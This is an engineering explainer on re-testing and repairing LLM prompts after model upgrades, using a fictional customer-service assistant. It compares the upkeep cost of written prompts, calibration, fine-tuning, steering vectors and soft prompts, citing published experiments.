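The first test runs the old prompt on both models with settings as similar as possible. Keeping the same settings in the code isn't always enough, because defaults change. For example, developers can choose how much OpenAI's newer models reason before answering. If a request doesn't specify this, GPT-5.6 uses a medium amount, whereas GPT-5.4 commonly used none, so an unchanged request can become slower and more expensive.

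An upgrade can also make other settings unavailable. OpenAI tells developers moving to its GPT-6 models to remove the temperature setting, which controls randomness, from any request that uses reasoning. Log probabilities aren't available for those requests either. A team that kept its tests repeatable by setting the temperature to zero will have to run each case several times instead.

OpenAI recommends comparing configurations in a fixed order. The first run uses the old model, prompt and settings. The second changes only the model, and the third uses less reasoning. The fourth adds the smallest repair needed to fix the failures. The team tests new features separately at the end. Each run differs from an earlier one in only one respect, so the team can tell what caused a change.

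### Sorting the failures

Suppose Acme runs 400 saved conversations on the new model. Of these, 24 that used to pass now fail, and 10 that used to fail now pass. The pass rate has fallen by only 3.5 points, but customers would notice the 24 new failures. The team reads those failures and sorts them by cause.

| Failures | What happens | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Eva asks which policy the customer has before giving the office hours | The new model asks more questions by default | Add an instruction |
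| 6 | Eva won't explain what a policy covers | The model applies the rule against promises too broadly | Reword the rule |
| 4 | The reply stops in the middle of a sentence | Reasoning has used up the output limit | Raise the limit |
| 3 | The reply is fine but the judge fails it | The judge penalizes the new style | Correct the judge |
| 2 | The reply passes when repeated | Random variation | Leave the prompt alone |

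Only 15 of the 24 failures concern the prompt, so the team should fix the output limit and the judge before it edits or optimizes the prompt. Anthropic advises developers to set a large output limit when they use Claude Opus 5's highest reasoning settings, so that the model has room to think and act.

Some causes may lie outside the main prompt. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in other files an application gives it, and that unclear or conflicting instructions in them can make it stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing those files. If Acme's software adds policy documents to Eva's prompt, an old line such as "Agents must confirm the customer's identity first" could explain some of the unnecessary questions.

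### Removing old instructions, then repairing

The team should try removing instructions before it adds any, because every new line competes with the old ones. The best candidates for removal are instructions written to correct the old model. For example, GPT-5.6 is more concise by default than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI warns that a general instruction such as "Be concise" can now make replies too short. Eva's 80-word limit is different because the product requires it regardless of the model.

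OpenAI suggests removing one group of instructions or examples at a time and rerunning the same tests after each removal. The tests can miss the loss of a rule, as they can when an optimizer drops one. Before trying to delete an instruction, the team should therefore check it against the list of requirements and write a test for it if none exists. A record of why someone added each line, and for which model, also helps.

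The repairs can then be short. For the unnecessary questions, the team could add "If the answer is in this prompt, give it before asking anything." For the refusals, it could replace "Make no promises on Acme's behalf" with "Explain what a policy covers, but never say that Acme will pay a particular claim." Each repair should address one group of failures, and the team should rerun all the tests after each, including the ones that already passed. It should then score the finished prompt on conversations it set aside at the start, a step that Tursio's account leaves out.

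### Releasing the new version

Saved conversations can't contain everything customers will ask, so the new version should handle only a small share of conversations at first. Acme could send it 5% of new conversations and keep each conversation on one version until it ends, because switching versions of Eva partway through may give the customer contradictory answers.

A small release exposes common problems quickly and rare ones slowly. If Eva has 1,000 conversations a day, a release to 5% of them covers 50. At that rate, a fault that affects 1% of conversations takes about six days to have a 95% chance of appearing even once, and someone still has to notice it. For failures that would do serious harm, such as a promised payout, the team should rely on targeted tests before the release rather than wait for customers to find them.

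During the release, the team should compare the new version with the old one over the same days. Comparing it with last month's results could be misleading, because customers ask different things after a storm or a price increase. Useful measures include unreadable replies, refusals, requests for a human agent, response time and the cost of each resolved conversation. The cost can rise even if the prompt doesn't get longer. Providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt if they have recently processed and stored it, but OpenAI warns that GPT-5.6 stores text differently, so an existing prompt may lose the discount.

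If something goes wrong, the team should restore the old prompt, model and settings together. Restoring only the old prompt would pair it with the new model, the combination that produced 24 new failures in the first test. Restoring only the old model would pair it with a prompt that the team cut and reworded for the new model, a combination it may never have tested. A single switch that changes all three avoids both mistakes.

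The same switch is useful for ordinary prompt edits, but after a model upgrade it works only until the old snapshot shuts down on January 14. Acme will have four days to switch back if it moves all its customers to the new version on January 10, or a month if it moves them by mid-December. After January 14, it will need another model already tested with Eva's prompt to fall back on, unless OpenAI agrees to sell it dedicated capacity for the old one, which OpenAI says may be possible in some cases.

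## Counting upkeep across tasks and choosing between methods

Acme has only two prompts to maintain, but a larger company may have dozens, and a model upgrade affects all of them at once. A simple formula estimates the hours this takes in a year:

$$H = T \times U \times (t + f \times r).$$

$T$ is the number of tasks, each with its own prompt, and $U$ is the number of upgrades a year. After each upgrade, someone spends $t$ hours testing each prompt. A share $f$ of the prompts fail, and each failure takes $r$ hours to repair.

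Take these invented inputs: 40 tasks, three upgrades a year, one hour to test a prompt, 30% of prompts failing and six hours per repair. The yearly total is

$$40 \times 3 \times (1 + 0.3 \times 6) = 336 \text{ hours}.$$

If an optimizer does the repairs and each one needs only an hour of review, the total falls to 156 hours plus 36 optimization runs. The runs would cost about $400 at the $11.34 per run that Chen measured for GEPA.

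That saving assumes every run succeeds. If half of them fail and someone repairs those 18 prompts by hand, the total is 264 hours. The optimizer also needs labeled examples. If labeling takes five hours per task, as in the break-even example for one prompt, 40 tasks take 200 hours, and the company would not save time overall until the second year.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the yearly hours after halving one input at a time.

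| Input halved | Repair by hand | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 336 | 156 |
| Number of tasks | 168 | 78 |
| Upgrades a year | 168 | 78 |
| Share of prompts that fail | 228 | 138 |
| Hours to repair or review | 228 | 138 |
| Hours to test | 276 | 96 |

The number of tasks and upgrades matters most because it multiplies everything else. A company could cover several tasks with one prompt, but the longer prompt would make the model more likely to miss an instruction. It could also keep the rules that all its prompts share in one block of text, so that one repair would reach every prompt, although all 40 would still need testing. Once repair is automatic, testing takes 120 of the 156 hours, so faster tests save more time than better repairs.

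The number of upgrades is the easiest input to estimate, because providers publish retirement dates. OpenAI's April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months when it shuts down, and its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 will have lasted 16. A company that adopts a snapshot at release and keeps it for 16 months upgrades 0.75 times a year, which cuts the 336 hours to 84. A company would upgrade three times a year only if it also made voluntary upgrades or used models from several providers.

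Published figures measure something slightly different from the share of prompts that fail. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points in a model update. If a prompt leaves ten requirements unstated and they fail independently, the chance of at least one such drop is $1 - 0.941^{10}$, or about 46%. Failures probably cluster in certain prompts, which would lower that share, so a failure share of 30% is plausible but not established.

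The hours per prompt are the least certain part of the estimate. Tursio's migration times cover a whole application, so converting them to hours per prompt would require knowing the number of people and prompts involved. A company can get a better estimate by recording the time it spends on a few prompts during one upgrade.

### What each method requires

Other methods might require less upkeep. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering by eight criteria, including reliability, the data required and how easily a team can undo the change. The table below adds the work of moving to a new base model, which the paper's criteria don't include. The last row covers soft prompts, short sequences of learned numbers that the model receives alongside the words of a prompt.

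| Method | Access needed | Work when the base model changes | Tasks served | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Any text interface | Retest, then repair failures | Usually one | Tests, or reading the prompt |
| Averaging over prompts | Any text interface | Retest all versions | One | The versions disagree |
| Calibration | Output probabilities | Estimate the bias again | One | Tests on labeled inputs |
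| Training on many phrasings | Weights | Train again | Many | Answers change with wording |
| Fine-tuning for a task | Weights, or a provider's service | Train again | Usually one | Tests of this task and of other abilities |
| Representation edit | Activations | Find the vector and strength again | One trait across many tasks | Comparison with the edit switched off |
| Soft prompt | Input vectors, and gradients for training | Train again or convert | Usually one | Tests only, since nobody can read it |

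Fine-tuned weights, steering vectors and soft prompts all depend on a particular model, so a team that uses any of them still has work to do when it upgrades. A written prompt will run on the new model, though it may work poorly. Whichever method the team uses, it can also reuse its training examples and tests.

### Averaging and calibration

*Mind Your Format* (2024) averages a model's predictions over several prompt templates. This raised accuracy for every model and prediction method tested and made the choice of template matter less. However, averaging over five templates takes five model runs per input, and the paper presents the method only as a baseline for less compute-intensive methods to improve on.

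Suppose each topic-sorting request contains 300 tokens, and a task handles 100,000 messages a month at $2 per million tokens. Using one template costs $60 a month, and averaging over five costs $300. Across 40 such tasks, the extra $240 a month per task comes to $115,200 a year. The 336 hours of upkeep would cost only $20,160 at $60 an hour. With 1,000 messages a month per task, averaging would add $1,152 a year.

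Software can combine topic labels from five templates by counting votes, but it can't average five different replies from Eva. For tasks with short answers, disagreement between templates is a useful warning, because the software can send a 3–2 split to a person. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, since a new model's default behavior may shift all five in the same direction.

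Calibration corrects a model's bias toward certain answers and requires little extra computation. *Batch Calibration* (2023) estimates this bias from the model's average predictions over a batch of unlabeled inputs. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the method made results vary less across different few-shot examples, example orders, label words and ten templates. A well-designed template improved the results further.

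The batch average can't separate bias from real demand. If half of Acme's customers ask about cars, a high average for "car" is partly correct, and calibration may lower it too far. You also have to repeat the estimate for each new setting, as Sadrieh points out in a review of these methods. Many current models can't be calibrated this way at all. For example, OpenAI doesn't return the log probabilities the method needs for GPT-6 requests that use reasoning.

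### Training on many phrasings

Training can also teach a model to give the same answer however someone words the request. Sadrieh compared several ways to do this, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 from kinds of task not seen in training. Sadrieh fully fine-tuned the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Sadrieh used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

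The simplest method shuffles all the templates together in the training data. Among the methods that only rearrange the training data, it had the highest average score on three of the four models, 1.4 to 2.6 points above training with one template per dataset, but it didn't reliably make individual answers more consistent. PPCL adds a penalty when equivalent prompts produce different output probabilities. It scored best on every measure with the larger Llama model but did worse than single-template training on both Qwen models. The penalty seems to have made answers consistent mainly on the kinds of task used in training.

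Sadrieh's own methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, change how training combines the templates. Each template produces a gradient, which gives a direction and size of change for every weight. In the smaller Llama model, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights, and averaging canceled about a fifth of the gradients' size. Prompt-TIES merges the gradients in three steps:

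1. Drop the smallest 20% of each template's values.
2. For each weight, choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Average only the values that point in that direction.

If three templates give a weight the values +4, +3 and −1, the ordinary average is +2, while Prompt-TIES uses +3.5. Prompt-DARE does the same but drops values at random in the first step.

On the two fully fine-tuned models, these methods nearly halved per-example variance, which measures how much the score on one example changes between templates. Llama's average score fell somewhat, while Qwen's was higher than with any other method. The advantage disappeared with LoRA. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA's added weights don't share a common set of coordinates, so merging them one by one doesn't work.

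Consistent errors may account for part of the improvement. The variance measure leaves out examples that the model gets wrong under every template, so an example that goes from sometimes right to always wrong no longer counts. Sadrieh read six difficult examples. Prompt-TIES produced the same answer under every template on four of them, and on one the answer was wrong every time.

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) uses the same four models and divides the datasets the same way, but it compares methods by their average, best and worst scores across templates, which can hide flips that cancel out.

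A larger model may help as much as special training. The lowest per-example variance was 0.06 for the small models and less than 0.03 for the 8B models, although different training methods complicate that comparison. Even after training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 34% to 57% of the average score.

One robust model can serve all 40 tasks. Training it takes six to ten hours, on one high-end GPU for the small models and four for the larger ones. The company has to repeat this training for every new base model. The training mainly protects against rewording and doesn't ensure that the next model will have the same defaults, so the company still has to test each prompt after an upgrade.

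### Fine-tuning for one task

Fine-tuning on a single task usually improves that task reliably, according to Ostermann and colleagues, but full fine-tuning is expensive and can damage other abilities. LoRA costs much less. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices and only they are trained. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a LoRA rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, while $W$ contains 16.8 million. The product $BA$ is a correction to one particular $W$. A new model has different weights, and perhaps matrices of a different size, so the old correction may be useless or may not even fit.

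LoRA can still harm abilities outside the task. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) fine-tuned an image-and-text model to detect objects in specialized pictures. The LoRA setting with the best detection score reduced accuracy on a separate test of questions about images by 35% relative to the original model, a drop that the detection tests alone would not have revealed. If Acme fine-tuned one model to sort topics and also used it for Eva, it would have to retest Eva too.

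Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily reduce upkeep. Every task needs retraining on a new base model, so $f$ becomes 1. If each retraining takes two hours of a person's time, the 40 tasks need

$$40 \times 3 \times (1 + 1 \times 2) = 360 \text{ hours},$$

slightly more than repairing prompts by hand.

A company that runs an open model itself can keep the same weights for as long as it likes, though it has to pay for hosting. With one upgrade a year, fine-tuning takes 120 hours and written prompts on the same model would take 112, so the saving comes from upgrading less often. Fine-tuning is therefore worthwhile only if it gives better results or shorter prompts, and the GEPA experiments suggest that a prompt search can sometimes match a limited amount of training.

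### Steering vectors compared with prompts

A steering vector can apply to every prompt a model receives, so one vector for politeness could replace 40 separate instructions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such vectors with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its replies to ordinary instructions.

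For each of 500 concepts, the researchers generated 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. The simplest vector, DiffMean, is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets:

$$v = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-).$$

Generating the texts costs less than one cent per concept, so making new vectors after an upgrade could be cheap. But the team would also have to choose a layer and a strength again. With every steering method, greater strength made replies less relevant to the instruction.

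An LLM judge gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. A fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the user's question therefore scores 0. The table averages the results over the two layers tested in each model.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
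|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning through activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting tied for first on the small model and led clearly on the larger one, even though a language model had written each prompt from just the concept's description. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features without labeled data, scored lowest in this table, though several other kinds of vector scored lower in the full comparison. The concepts came from an automatically labeled list of such features, many of them about particular words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the sparse autoencoders' low scores.

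Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, addressed that weakness by matching features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the strength for each feature. Steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA score, but prompting still did better. Their method keeps the features that best match a tag and seem able to influence the output, but a company that needs a particular behavior can't choose its goals by which features work well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

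Another approach, used in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), is to measure how a prompt changes a model's activations and train a steering module to imitate the change. The best versions compared well with other steering methods, but the paper still describes activation steering in general as struggling to outperform prompting.

The specificity of the goal makes a large difference. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ComplexIF, tested 72 goals at three levels of specificity. A broad goal might be enthusiasm, a narrower one celebratory emphasis, and an exact one the word "hooray". The table gives average scores out of 4 on Gemma 2 9B, calculated from the paper's detailed results. RePS is a vector trained on pairs of good and bad replies.

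| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The paper's text gives slightly lower averages for the vectors than its table does, but the pattern is the same. Vectors matched prompting on broad traits, while DiffMean did no better than an unsteered model on exact wording. A vector might therefore make Eva warmer but probably couldn't make Eva give the right office hours. Both benchmarks test whether a model adds something to its replies, and neither directly tests a rule such as never promising a payout.

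### Soft prompts and new model versions

A soft prompt is a few input vectors tuned by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed, so removing it restores the original model exactly. In *Your Model Already Knows*, one to three learned vectors matched the best LoRA score for object detection, 14.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, without harming the model's other abilities.

The researchers then used the learned vectors unchanged on a newer model, which scored 0.8 points higher with them than without them. On the original model, the soft prompts had scored 1.7 to 3.4 points higher than the text prompts, so much of the benefit seems to have been lost. The gain is also uncertain, because results varied by 20% to 28% between repeated training runs and the reported scores come from single runs. Reusing the vectors requires both models to accept inputs of the same size.

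Converting a soft prompt into words may be a safer way to move it to a new model. The researchers prompted the model, with the learned vectors in place, to describe what it was looking for, then condensed the descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt did as well as the best prompt search they tested and better than GEPA. A team would have to do this before losing access to the old model.

Converting the numbers in soft prompts directly makes sense for very large collections. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied recommendation systems that learn a separate soft prompt for each user. They trained an adapter, a small network that turns the old model's soft prompts into ones for the new model. For 30,287 Amazon reviewers, retraining every soft prompt took 24 hours, while training the adapter on 2,000 users took 0.48 hours.

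An adapter trained on all the users predicted star ratings with a typical error of 0.91, compared with 0.94 after full retraining and 1.24 with random vectors. It may have had a lower error than full retraining because it has 88 million parameters and learns from everyone's ratings, while each soft prompt learns from about 39. This result therefore doesn't show how much of each user's old soft prompt the adapter preserved. A company with 40 tasks would have only 40 soft prompts to train an adapter on, so retraining them would probably be simpler.

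### Conditions that favor each method

Written prompts are the best starting point for most teams, particularly those that use hosted models or whose rules change often. Updating the office hours in a prompt takes a minute, and a lawyer can read the result. Automatic repair becomes worthwhile once a company has enough tasks and labeled examples to justify the setup work over several upgrades.

Averaging suits low-volume decisions with short answers where mistakes are serious, such as flagging a claim for investigation. Calibration suits sorting tasks on models that return probabilities, as long as each batch has a fairly balanced mix of topics or the team knows what mix to expect.

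Training on many phrasings makes sense for a company that runs its own small model and has many employees writing prompts for it. The evidence for gradient merging covers only full fine-tuning of models with up to 1 billion parameters, so a company with a larger model would do better to start with shuffled templates and check whether individual answers become more consistent.

Fine-tuning for one task suits a stable, high-volume job with plenty of correct examples, especially if it allows a much shorter prompt. The topic sorter could be a good candidate if Acme ran an open model. Eva is a poor candidate while the policies and rules keep changing, because each change could require new training examples.

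A steering vector is worth testing when many prompts on an open model need the same broad trait, or when the team wants to adjust that trait's strength without editing text. Exact requirements should stay in the prompt. Soft prompts are most attractive when a system needs thousands of small variations on one task, such as one per user, because nobody could write or review that many prompts by hand.
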